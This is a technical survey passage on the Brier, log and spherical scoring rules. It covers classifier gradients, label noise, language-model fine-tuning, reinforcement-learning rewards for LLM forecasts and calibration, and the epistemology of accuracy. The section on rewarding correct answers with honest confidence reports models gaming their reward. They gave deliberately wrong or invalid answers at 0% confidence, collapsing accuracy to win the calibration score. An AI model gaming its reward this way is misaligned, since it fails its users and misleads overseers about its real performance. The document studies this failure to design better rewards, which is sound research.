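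| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −0.67 | −0.44 | −0.38 |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | −0.99 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The last row shows a confident mistake, which receives the strongest correction in the table under the log loss. Under the Brier loss, the correction is about a tenth of the one for a uniform forecast, and under the spherical loss about a fortieth. Both of these corrections contain a factor of p_1, so they disappear as the probability of the true class approaches zero. This happens because the Brier and spherical losses are bounded, so they have to flatten out as the true class's logit keeps falling. Rescaling the loss does not help, because it changes every row by the same factor.

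A classifier that starts out confidently wrong can therefore stay wrong for a long time under the Brier or spherical loss. Training on the Brier loss can also raise the logit of a class that did not occur. In the last row, the gradient for class 3 is −0.02, so its logit rises about half as fast as that of the true class. This happens because moving probability away from class 2 lowers the Brier loss whichever class receives it.

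The log loss has no upper limit, but its gradient with respect to the logits is the difference between the forecast and a corner of the triangle, so the gradient's length never exceeds √2. Sarkar gives a general upper limit on the gradient for losses with bounded curvature, and for the Brier loss this limit is also √2. A single confident mistake therefore cannot produce a very large gradient in the logits under either loss.

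### Mislabelled data

Weak corrections for confident mistakes can be useful when the label is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) for a picture of class 2 that is mislabelled as class 1. All three losses push the logit of class 2 down, but the gradient with respect to that logit is 0.98 for the log loss, 0.06 for the Brier loss and 0.01 for the spherical loss.

Bad labels still affect the bounded losses. A correctly labelled picture with the same forecast pulls the logit of class 2 up, and under all three losses this pull is 49 times weaker than the downward pull from the wrong label. The ratio is the same because the pulls must balance on average when the forecast matches the label frequencies. If 2% of such pictures have wrong labels, split evenly between the other classes, all three losses lead to the same forecast for them. The losses differ only in how they weight different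 kinds of picture when the classifier cannot fit them all. The log loss gives more weight to pictures whose labels contradict a confident forecast than to pictures with uncertain forecasts, while the Brier and spherical losses do the reverse.

Sarkar's experiments suggest that the benefit is small. In one test, 40% of the training labels for images of handwritten digits were wrong at random, and the test labels were clean. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 91.5% with the log loss and 92.1% with a weighted version of the Brier loss. The gap was larger when each wrong label was the next digit up (69.8% against 73.4%), but it was smaller than the variation between runs.

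An improper loss, the absolute error between forecast and outcome vector, did better with the random errors. Training on it gave an accuracy of 92.6% and cut the log loss on the clean test labels from 0.762 to 0.266. It equals 2(1 − p_i), twice the linear score. A classifier trained on a strictly proper loss learns the noisy label frequencies, in which the right digit has a probability of only 60%. The linear score rewards exaggerating the most likely class, which here undoes the noise. Boundedness and strict properness together are therefore not enough for robustness to bad labels, as Sarkar also concludes.

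### Training language models

Shao and colleagues first trained translation and summarisation models from scratch, applying each loss token by token. On all three data sets, training with the log loss gave the fastest improvement and the best final model, followed by the spherical loss and then the Brier loss.

The gradients may explain this. At the start of training, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 1/32,000. The gradient for the correct token is then about −1 under the log loss, −0.006 under the spherical loss and −0.00006 under the Brier loss, which is the order in which the models learned. Shao and colleagues also suspect the gradients, but say that their training settings, which earlier researchers had chosen for the log loss, may be another cause. Optimisers that rescale their steps would remove part of the difference.

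The order changed when the experiments started from models already trained with the log loss. These models usually give the correct token a reasonable probability, so the bounded losses no longer have vanishing gradients. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one (higher is better). The first row is for a small model that finished its training with each loss. The other rows are for LLaMA models tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples, with scores averaged over four translation directions.

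| Model | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, English to German | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

These gains are in the quality of the text, not the probabilities. When Shao and colleagues tracked the small model during fine-tuning, its log score became much worse as its BLEU score improved. BLEU grades only the text the model produces, and a model can produce better text while giving far too little probability to rare words. Shao and colleagues suggest that a second loss helps a model escape a region where the first one has stalled, but their experiments do not separate this explanation from others.

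When the original model had used label smoothing, fine-tuning it with the plain Brier loss lowered the average BLEU score over ten languages from 33.9 to 33.6. The bounded losses enforce smoothing only weakly, so Shao and colleagues added a log penalty for every token whose probability fell below its smoothed target. This raised the average to 34.5 with the Brier loss and 34.4 with the spherical loss.

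A more recent experiment also found an advantage for the Brier loss late in training. In *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026) studied models that generate text by gradually removing noise from the vectors that represent tokens. They trained the same pretrained models further with different losses, for equal amounts of training. The Brier loss on token probabilities produced better text than the log loss on two data sets. It also produced better text than the squared error between vectors, which cannot distinguish two forecasts with the same average vector. They measured quality by how predictable the text was to another language model, so this result too concerns the text and not calibration.

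### Learning forecasts from rewards

Language models that reason before they give a forecast usually learn by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce answers that earned high rewards. A proper score can enter this process without anyone writing it down. Suppose a model picks class a with probability p_a and receives the reward y_a − p_a, where y_a is 1 if the pick is correct and 0 otherwise. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that the average training step is

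Σ_a p_a (y_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ_a (y_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ_a (p_a − y_a)²,

where ∇ stands for the gradient. This is half a step down the Brier loss. If the reward is simply 1 for a correct pick, the average reward is p_i, which is the linear score. Models trained that way therefore have an incentive to become overconfident. When the correct class is known, *Narrow Decision Models* recommends using the scoring rule directly, since random picks only add noise.

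Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared the three scores as rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, such as whether a named candidate would win an election. The model read only news from before a cutoff date, reasoned, and gave a probability. It made eight attempts at each question, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

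A common version of this method also divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Turtel and colleagues left this step out because it can remove the incentive for honesty. In the earlier example, the event has a 70% chance, and forecasts of 60% and 80% have equal expected Brier scores. If a group consists of these two forecasts, the division gives the better-scoring one +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between their scores. The 80% forecast scores better 70% of the time, so training pushes the model towards higher probabilities.

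A similar division causes a different problem in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), which examines a reward that sums the log score, the spherical score and a score for ordered classes. The sum is proper, but training estimates the reward's effect by adding random noise that shrinks over time. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the estimate grow as the noise shrinks, so the estimate gradually outweighs the ordinary log loss used alongside it.

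The next table gives results from Turtel and colleagues on 965 questions the model had not seen. It uses the yes/no version of the Brier score. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies across ten bins. Lower values are better in every column.

| Reward in training | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
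| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

Training with any of the three scores helped far more than the choice among them. Training with the log reward lowered the Brier score by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.030), while the Brier scores of the three trained models were within 0.0032 of each other. Always forecasting the base rate of 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. Relative to this baseline, the untrained model had a skill score of about 9% and the trained models had skill scores of 18% to 19%.

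Each row comes from a single training run, and a different random seed could change the order. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three seeds each. The Brier reward's small lead in Brier score disappeared, with averages of 0.1651 for the log reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward, and individual runs ranging from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The log reward kept its lead in log loss, and all three log runs beat all three Brier runs. If the two rewards performed equally well, that result would still happen by chance one time in twenty. There are no repeated runs for the spherical reward.

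The rewards may also lead to different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement into less bias, less random noise and more information about the outcome. The Brier reward gained more from information and the log reward more from reduced noise, across all three seeds. This difference matters when combining several forecasts from the same model, because averaging removes noise but cannot add information. When they took the median of five forecasts per question in the original runs, the Brier score fell to 0.1610 with the Brier reward and 0.1627 with the log reward.

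They also tried two rewards from the two-parameter family of Buja, Stuetzle and Shen. One concentrated its weight on thresholds near 50%, so it was close to rewarding accuracy. The model trained with it did worst of the five, with a Brier score of 0.173 and a calibration error of 0.095, and its forecasts took about seven times as much text as the spherical model's. All five runs used the same training settings, so they do not show how well each reward could do with settings tuned for it.

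*REHEARSE* (2025) found even smaller differences in another use of the scores. A language model plays a game in which a proper score sets the points for its stated confidence, then uses the record of the game to help judge its confidence on real questions. With two models, two data sets and five seeds, the log score beat another strictly proper score in 11 of 16 comparisons. Its average advantage was 0.011 in calibration error and 0.007 in Brier score, within the variation between seeds.

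### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

In these forecasting experiments, the model could not influence the event. When a model answers a question and then states its confidence, it controls both the forecast and whether the answer is correct. If it is rewarded only for calibration, it can easily maximize the reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where a model trained only on the Brier score of its confidence ended with an accuracy of zero and a perfect Brier score.

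The natural remedy is to add a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Whether it works depends on the score. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, and suppose the model reports it honestly. With the yes/no Brier score, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p².

This always rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. With the log score, the expected reward is

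p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

and its slope is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, so in that range a better answer earns less. With the spherical score, the expected reward is

p + √(p² + (1 − p)²) − 1,

and its slope is 1 − (1 − 2p)/√(p² + (1 − p)²). The fraction equals 1 at p = 0 and is smaller for every higher p, so the expected reward always rises, as it does with the Brier score.

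| Chance of being correct | With Brier | With log | With spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | −0.225 | 0.006 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | −0.313 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.193 | 0.207 |
| 0.65 | 0.423 | 0.003 | 0.388 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.575 | 0.806 |

The log column has a second threshold, at a success probability of about 0.648. Below it, an honest attempt earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. This higher threshold is the relevant one for most questions, because a model can almost always find an answer that is certainly wrong.

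Damani and colleagues' general condition is that, at every confidence level p, the loss for a correct answer may exceed the loss for a wrong one by at most the reward for correctness. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to rewards for correctness that vary with confidence. If the total reward is proper, it is enough to check that a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at confidences close to 0%.

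The Brier and spherical scores only just pass this test, since right and wrong answers earn the same reward at 0% confidence. The Brier score fails it when summed over both classes, because the penalty doubles. The expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5, so a model would then do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

In an artificial task, Damani and colleagues asked a model to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the log score added to the correctness reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. With the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time and well calibrated. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, adding the log score did not lead to this behavior. Accuracy was 59.5% and calibration error 0.07 with the log score, 62.1% and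 0.03 with the Brier score, and 63.0% and 0.37 with the correctness reward alone.

Tan and colleagues did find the collapse on realistic questions, using a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. They randomly removed some of the documents from HotpotQA, which made some of the questions much harder. The table shows accuracy on these questions and on the easier part of DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

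| Score added to the correctness reward | Wrong answers pay better below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier (yes/no) | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier with double weight | 0.5 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Log | 0.648 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The damage is greatest where the theory predicts it, with the higher threshold and on the harder questions. But the thresholds do not predict every case. On another set of mathematics problems, the log version answered 27% of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 32% for the version rewarded for correctness alone, even though deliberate mistakes would have earned a higher reward on most of them. Training rewards only what a model tries, so a model that seldom makes deliberate mistakes may never learn to make them.

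One way to keep the log score's severe penalty for confident mistakes is to reduce the score's weight and limit the range of confidence. Tan and colleagues gave the log score a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which satisfies the condition for any confidence above 1/203. Accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness reward on all four data sets. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which uses the log score as the only reward, also clips it, so the model cannot learn to distinguish between confidences beyond the clipping point.

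Another way is to change the formula. Tan and colleagues tested a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. This is MacKay's strictly proper rule for earthquakes, with a wrong answer in place of the earthquake. At the same confidence, a correct answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong one. Accuracy held up on three of the four data sets but fell from 53% to 33% on the easier DeepMath problems. Satisfying the condition therefore does not guarantee that training goes well.

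A third way is to train the answers and the confidence separately. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier reward only to the part of its output that discusses and states its confidence. Training then doesn't reward the model for giving worse answers, and the same is true with any strictly proper score. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 when the model learned both tasks together.

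## Which score measures the accuracy of a belief

Philosophers use the same three scores to study what people ought to believe. They express a degree of belief as a number from 0 to 1, called a credence. If it rains, a credence of 0.7 in rain is closer to the truth than one of 0.5. A score measures how close a whole set of credences is to the truth, and a lower loss means greater accuracy.

The aim is to derive rules of rationality from the goal of accuracy. Probabilism is the rule that credences should be coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. If exactly one of a set of classes occurs, the credences in those classes must then add up to 1. Conditionalization is the rule that when evidence rules out a class, its credence drops to 0 and the others grow by the same factor until they sum to 1 again. The traditional defence of both rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept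 a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, explain the appeal of a defence based on accuracy instead of money.

Strict propriety is enough to justify conditionalization. After the evidence arrives, the expected loss is an average weighted by the old credences given that evidence, and a strictly proper score makes this average lowest for exactly those credences. Greaves and Wallace proved this in 2006. The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores are all strictly proper, so the result doesn't favour any of them.

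The argument for probabilism, which James Joyce published in 1998, is different. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Their Brier loss is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would give 0.32 and 0.72, which is better in both cases. The person can therefore see that the original credences are defective without knowing anything about the weather. In general, if n credences sum to s, subtracting (s − 1)/n from each lowers the Brier loss by (s − 1)²/n whichever class occurs. (If that would make a credence negative, the nearest point in the triangle of forecasts still beats the original.)

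### The case for the Brier score

The argument requires a reason to measure accuracy with the Brier score. Joyce derived the measure's properties from six conditions. The philosopher John Norton, a critic of the whole approach, examines the two strongest in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*. Under Weak Convexity, if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate. Joyce's reason was that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". Under Symmetry, a mixture of 30% of one such set and 70% of the other is as accurate as the reverse mixture. Replacing the square in the Brier score with any other power violates Symmetry.

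By 2009 Joyce had conceded that not all of the conditions were well justified, but he offered a new example in favour of convexity. An urn holds nine white balls and one black ball, so someone has a credence of 0.1 that a ball drawn at random is black. The ball drawn is in fact black. A pill would randomly raise or lower that credence by 0.01, and Joyce asks whether we should advise the person to take it. Under a convex score, the possible loss of accuracy is larger than the possible gain.

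In 2016, Richard Pettigrew argued for the Brier score on the basis that inaccuracy is the distance between a person's credences and the ideal ones, which are 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods. In a passage quoted in Dunn's *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (2018), Pettigrew says we have no strong intuition about whether to measure that distance from the ideal or towards it, though we would expect to have one if the direction made a difference. The measure should therefore be symmetric, which leaves only the Brier score, much as Selten's neutrality axiom does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, two derivations from 2010, by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia, also single out the Brier score.

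Dunn replies that a lack of intuitions is weak evidence for symmetry. Also, one direction measures how far a credence of 0.7 is from a world where the proposition is true, while the other measures how far complete certainty is from a world where the proposition is only 70% true. There is no obvious reason why the two measurements should match. Norton objects to Selten's axiom on similar grounds, since one of the two distributions is the truth and the other is not.

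### The case for the log score

McCutcheon's arguments for scoring only the class that occurred, such as the one about the die that nobody rolled, apply to beliefs as well as forecasts. Joyce's pill seems to count against them, because the log score is not convex in the required sense with three or more classes. But McCutcheon agrees that the person in the urn example should refuse the pill, and refusing it gives a lower average log loss (2.303 instead of 2.308) once the credence in white changes to keep the sum at 1.

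With three classes, however, a pill might change only the credences in the two classes that did not occur. As in the comparison of Amy and Beatrice, this can worsen the Brier score but leaves the log score unchanged. McCutcheon sees no harm in this pill, because it never changes the person's credence in the class that occurred. Joyce's example therefore supports convexity only where the log score is already convex.

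McCutcheon also points to a result about uncertain evidence. Suppose someone with credences (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gets a blurry glimpse that lowers the credence in class 3 to 0.1 and gives no information about the other two. Richard Jeffrey's rule keeps classes 1 and 2 in the ratio 5 to 3, which gives (0.5625, 0.3375, 0.1). Among all credences with 0.1 for class 3, these have the lowest expected log loss, calculated with the old credences. The Brier score is best at (0.55, 0.35, 0.1) instead, which adds the same amount to classes 1 and 2. Leitgeb and Pettigrew, who found this conflict, were more willing to give up Jeffrey's rule than the Brier score. The spherical score also departs from the rule, with its best value at about (0.559, 0.341, 0.1).

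### Ruling out a suspect

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis used the difference between adding and scaling to object to the Brier score. Suppose Tom committed a murder, and a detective has credences of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 that the murderer is Tom, Dick or Harry, respectively. New evidence clears Harry but doesn't favor either of the other two, so the detective conditionalizes and ends up with credences of about 0.18, 0.82 and 0.

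| Score, when Tom did it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.215 | 1.339 |
| Log | 2.303 | 1.705 |
| Spherical | 0.845 | 0.783 |

The detective has eliminated a false hypothesis and almost doubled the credence in the true one, but the Brier score gets worse. Lewis and Fallis propose a principle called Elimination, under which accuracy must improve in every such case.

The log and spherical scores always satisfy it when the true class has a positive credence. If the eliminated class had credence k, conditionalization divides every other credence by 1 − k, so the log loss falls by −ln(1 − k), which is 0.598 here. The spherical score depends only on the ratios between the credences, so this division doesn't affect it. But conditionalization also removes k² from the sum of squares under the root, which makes the divisor smaller and raises the score.

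Under the Brier score, whether clearing an innocent suspect improves the score depends on the detective's initial credences. With two equally likely innocent suspects, clearing one worsens the score whenever the credence in the true culprit was below about 0.155. The score can also keep getting worse through a long investigation. If there are ten innocent suspects, and the detective considers each three times as likely to be guilty as the true culprit, the Brier loss starts at 1.030 and rises with every suspect cleared, reaching 1.125 when one innocent suspect remains. Clearing that suspect reduces the loss to 0. Lewis and Fallis argue that scientists mostly progress by eliminating false hypotheses and rarely eliminate them all, so a measure that often counts this progress as a loss of accuracy must be wrong.

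The detective would still expect the Brier score to improve, because Dick now seems the likely culprit. Calculated with the new credences, the expected loss falls from 0.642 to 0.298. But strict propriety guarantees only this expected improvement, and the objection is about actual accuracy. To show that a strictly proper score can fail to measure accuracy, Lewis and Fallis describe a Brier score that gives full weight to the belief that squirrels eat nuts and one millionth of that weight to every other belief. It is strictly proper, but nobody would say it measures the accuracy of someone's beliefs as a whole.

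### Replies for the Brier score

One reply is that true evidence can mislead. Five heads in a row may persuade someone that a fair coin is biased, and no reasonable score would improve as a result. Lewis and Fallis answer that the coin tosses favour one remaining hypothesis over another, whereas the evidence that clears Harry does not favour Dick over Tom.

Dunn argues that eliminating a falsehood can do harm if the falsehood was close to the truth. Suppose propositions A, B and C are all true, and someone is 80% confident that A is false but B and C are true. Most of the remaining credence is on A being true and B and C false. Learning A raises the credence in A from 0.2 to 1 but lowers the credences in B and C from about 0.81 to 0.03, which Dunn calls a bad trade. The Brier score over the eight combinations also gets worse, but only by accident, because it ignores how closely each combination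 resembles the truth. If C is false instead, the credences in A and C improve and only the credence in B gets worse, yet the Brier score still worsens. Dunn therefore recommends directly scoring the propositions that matter most and giving them larger weights. Lewis and Fallis accept that closeness to the truth can matter but treat it as separate from accuracy. In some problems, such as identifying a person, no wrong answer is closer to the truth than another.

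Dunn's other reply does apply to the detective. The new credences put 0.82 on a single innocent man, which may be worse than spreading a slightly larger total over two. Lewis and Fallis accept that concentration is a fault but think the Brier score penalizes it too heavily. If the detective had given Tom no credence, they would count the move from (0, ½, ½) to (0, 1, 0) as neutral, as the spherical score does, whereas the Brier loss rises from 1.5 to 2.

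In *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Park questions how we should compare changes in credence. Lewis and Fallis use ratios, by which the evidence raised the credences in Tom and Dick equally. In absolute terms, Tom gained 0.08 and Dick gained 0.37. Park proves that the Brier and log scores never get worse when the true class gains at least as much, in absolute terms, as every other class. The spherical score can get worse under the same condition. If class 1 is true, moving from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0) raises the spherical loss from 0.047 to 0.051.

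Park also argues that ratios give the wrong result for very specific hypotheses. Someone draws a card, and a lottery takes place only if it is a heart. Your ticket would then have one chance in 100 of winning. In fact, the card is a heart and your ticket wins. Learning that the card is not black doubles your credence in this outcome, but only from 0.0025 to 0.005, while your credence in a diamond rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Park thinks it is unclear that your credences have improved, and by the Brier score they have become worse.

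This shows that the Brier score reflects a consistent idea of progress, but not that the idea is right. Conditionalization adjusts probabilities by ratios, so Park's principle usually does not settle the disputed cases. Anyone who thinks that evidence unrelated to Tom and Dick should leave their relative standing unchanged and count as progress still has a good reason, from the elimination example, to prefer the log or spherical score.

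### Credences that do not add up to 1

That advantage applies only to coherent credences. An argument for probabilism also needs scores for incoherent ones, which lie outside the triangle of forecasts. The table shows the scores given by the three unchanged formulas when class 1 occurs.

| Credences | Sum | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 1 | 0.140 | 0.357 | 0.047 |
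| (0.35, 0.1, 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.435 | 1.050 | 0.047 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 2.000 | 0 | 0.423 |

Someone who is certain of every class gets a perfect log score, whichever class occurs. As Park notes, strict propriety then fails. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each class expects a loss of 1.099, but would expect a loss of 0 from being certain of every class. The log rule in *Accuracy and the Imps* has the same weakness, because it averages over propositions but counts only the true ones. McCutcheon avoids this by leaving the inaccuracy of incoherent credences undefined, but we then cannot use the log score to show that anyone should be coherent.

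The spherical score stays the same when all the credences are multiplied by the same positive number, so incoherent credences always score the same as coherent ones in the same proportions. Of the three scores, only the Brier score, as it stands, penalises every set of credences that do not sum to 1.

The usual repair is to treat each proposition and its negation as a separate yes/no question and add up the losses. For the log score, when class i occurs, this gives

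−ln c_i − Σ_{j≠i} ln(1 − c_j),

where c_j is the credence in class j. Being certain of all three classes now brings an infinite loss. The repaired spherical score adds up two-class spherical losses in the same way. It gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) a loss of 0.117 and (0.35, 0.1, 0.05) a loss of 0.533. The Brier score needs no change because it is already a sum with one squared error for each class.

With this repair, all three scores prefer the coherent credences in the weather example, whatever the weather.

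| | Rain: (0.7, 0.5) | Rain: (0.6, 0.4) | Dry: (0.7, 0.5) | Dry: (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.340 | 0.320 | 0.740 | 0.720 |
| Log | 1.050 | 1.022 | 1.897 | 1.833 |
| Spherical | 0.374 | 0.336 | 0.899 | 0.891 |

Joel Predd and colleagues proved the general result in 2009. If a score is continuous, strictly proper and additive, meaning that it adds up a separate loss for each proposition, then for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones with a lower loss in every possible case. The proof generalises the geometry of the Brier score by using each score's Bregman divergence to measure how far credences are from the truth. The coherent credences closest to the incoherent ones by this measure are also closer than the incoherent ones to every possible truth. Similarly, if a point lies outside a triangle, the nearest point in the triangle is closer than the outside point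 to every corner.

The repair makes the log score non-local, and Lewis and Fallis show that both repaired scores violate Elimination. In the detective example, the repaired spherical loss rises from 1.342 to 1.566. The repaired log loss still falls, from 3.498 to 3.409, but it would rise if the initial credence in Tom were below about 0.087 and the other two suspects were equally likely.

They also prove that every additive, continuous and strictly proper score fails in this way if it treats truth and falsehood alike. Under a strictly proper score, someone with a credence of ½ expects a lower loss from ½ than from 1, so two credences of ½ in falsehoods have a lower total loss than one credence of 1 and one of 0. If Dick and Harry are both innocent, moving from (0, ½, ½) to (0, 1, 0) therefore increases the loss. By continuity, the loss also increases when the initial credence in Tom's guilt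 is tiny but positive, which is an elimination case. Lewis and Fallis conclude that no known score supports both probabilism and conditionalization.

### Dominance without additivity

Later theorems removed the assumption of additivity. Pettigrew announced such a result, but the proof was flawed, and Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss each found a correct one. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Pruss then identified the weakest condition that can replace continuity.

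One of Pruss's examples shows that some condition of this kind is necessary. The score in it amounts to the two-class spherical score plus a loss of 1 for favouring the wrong class, similar to the misclassification penalty in an earlier section. Suppose that some incoherent credences have a loss of 0.8 whether or not it rains. Every coherent person expects a lower loss from their own credences, since that expected loss is never above 0.793. But no coherent credences have a lower loss in both cases, because they must favour either rain or no rain (a tie counts as favouring rain), and if the one they favour is wrong, the loss is at least 1.293. The jump in the score leaves a gap between the losses of those who favour rain and those who do not, and Pruss's condition rules out such gaps.

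Lewis and Fallis's impossibility proof no longer applies if we drop additivity. For credences in a set of exclusive classes, we can take the spherical score and add (s − 1)², where s is the sum of the credences. (If all the credences are 0, we can set the loss to 2.) Coherent credences keep their usual spherical score, so Elimination holds. Rescaling incoherent credences to sum to 1 removes the penalty and leaves the rest of the score unchanged, so it lowers the loss whichever class occurs. This score supports both rules, but it does so by penalising people directly for breaking the rule it is supposed to justify.

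### Norton's objection

Norton argues that every accuracy argument for probabilism has this fault, though usually in a less obvious form. Suppose we replace the squares in the Brier score with another power. If someone has the same credence in each of three classes, the most accurate credences sum to 1 only if the exponent is exactly 2. They sum to 1.005 with an exponent of 2.01 and to 0.995 with 1.99. With 28 classes and an exponent of 4, the best choice is a credence of ¼ in every class, for a total of 7. With three classes and an exponent of 1, the best choice is a credence of 0 in every class. All these scores improve as credences in truths rise and credences in falsehoods fall. The idea of accuracy alone therefore does not lead to probabilism, because the result also depends on the choice of score.

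Norton rejects restricting the argument to strictly proper scores, because the definition of these scores already uses probabilities to calculate expectations. If someone's real credences are (0.35, 0.1, 0.05) and they use these numbers as weights to calculate an expected loss, every strictly proper score gives them the lowest expected loss for announcing (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Norton describes this as rewarding people for lying that their credences are probabilities. That is harmless when eliciting beliefs we already assume to be probabilities, but not when trying to prove that beliefs must be probabilities.

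Joyce's 2009 defence of strict propriety gives the best reply. If someone knows that a die is fair, a credence of 1/6 in each face is surely reasonable. A good measure of accuracy should not favour a change in this person's credences without new evidence. A power score with an exponent of 3 does favour a change, because it gives a lower loss to a credence of 0.309 in every face than to 1/6, whichever face comes up. Such examples are a reason to reject the other exponents without first assuming that all credences must be coherent. Known chances can take any coherent values, so the same reasoning supports strict propriety in general. The premise is only that each coherent set of credences is sometimes reasonable, and the theorem then shows that no incoherent set ever is.

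Norton replies that this premise favors only probabilities. In Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability, someone who knows nothing can assign 0 to every class, because 0 expresses a lack of support, not certainty that the class is false. A score that is fair to known chances already rules out this use of the numbers. Leitgeb and Pettigrew also ask why we should protect every probability function and no others.

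The reply refutes the objection that the choice of exponent is arbitrary. It also shows that the premise doesn't merely restate the conclusion, since someone could accept the die example and still expect some incoherent credences to be reasonable too. But the theorem requires coherent people to expect every incoherent alternative to score worse. The unchanged log score doesn't meet that requirement, even though it is strictly proper among coherent credences. The accuracy argument is therefore most convincing to people who already agree that a credence should be an estimate of truth, with 0 meaning certainly false. For someone who uses the numbers to record how much evidence they have, it provides much less reason to change.
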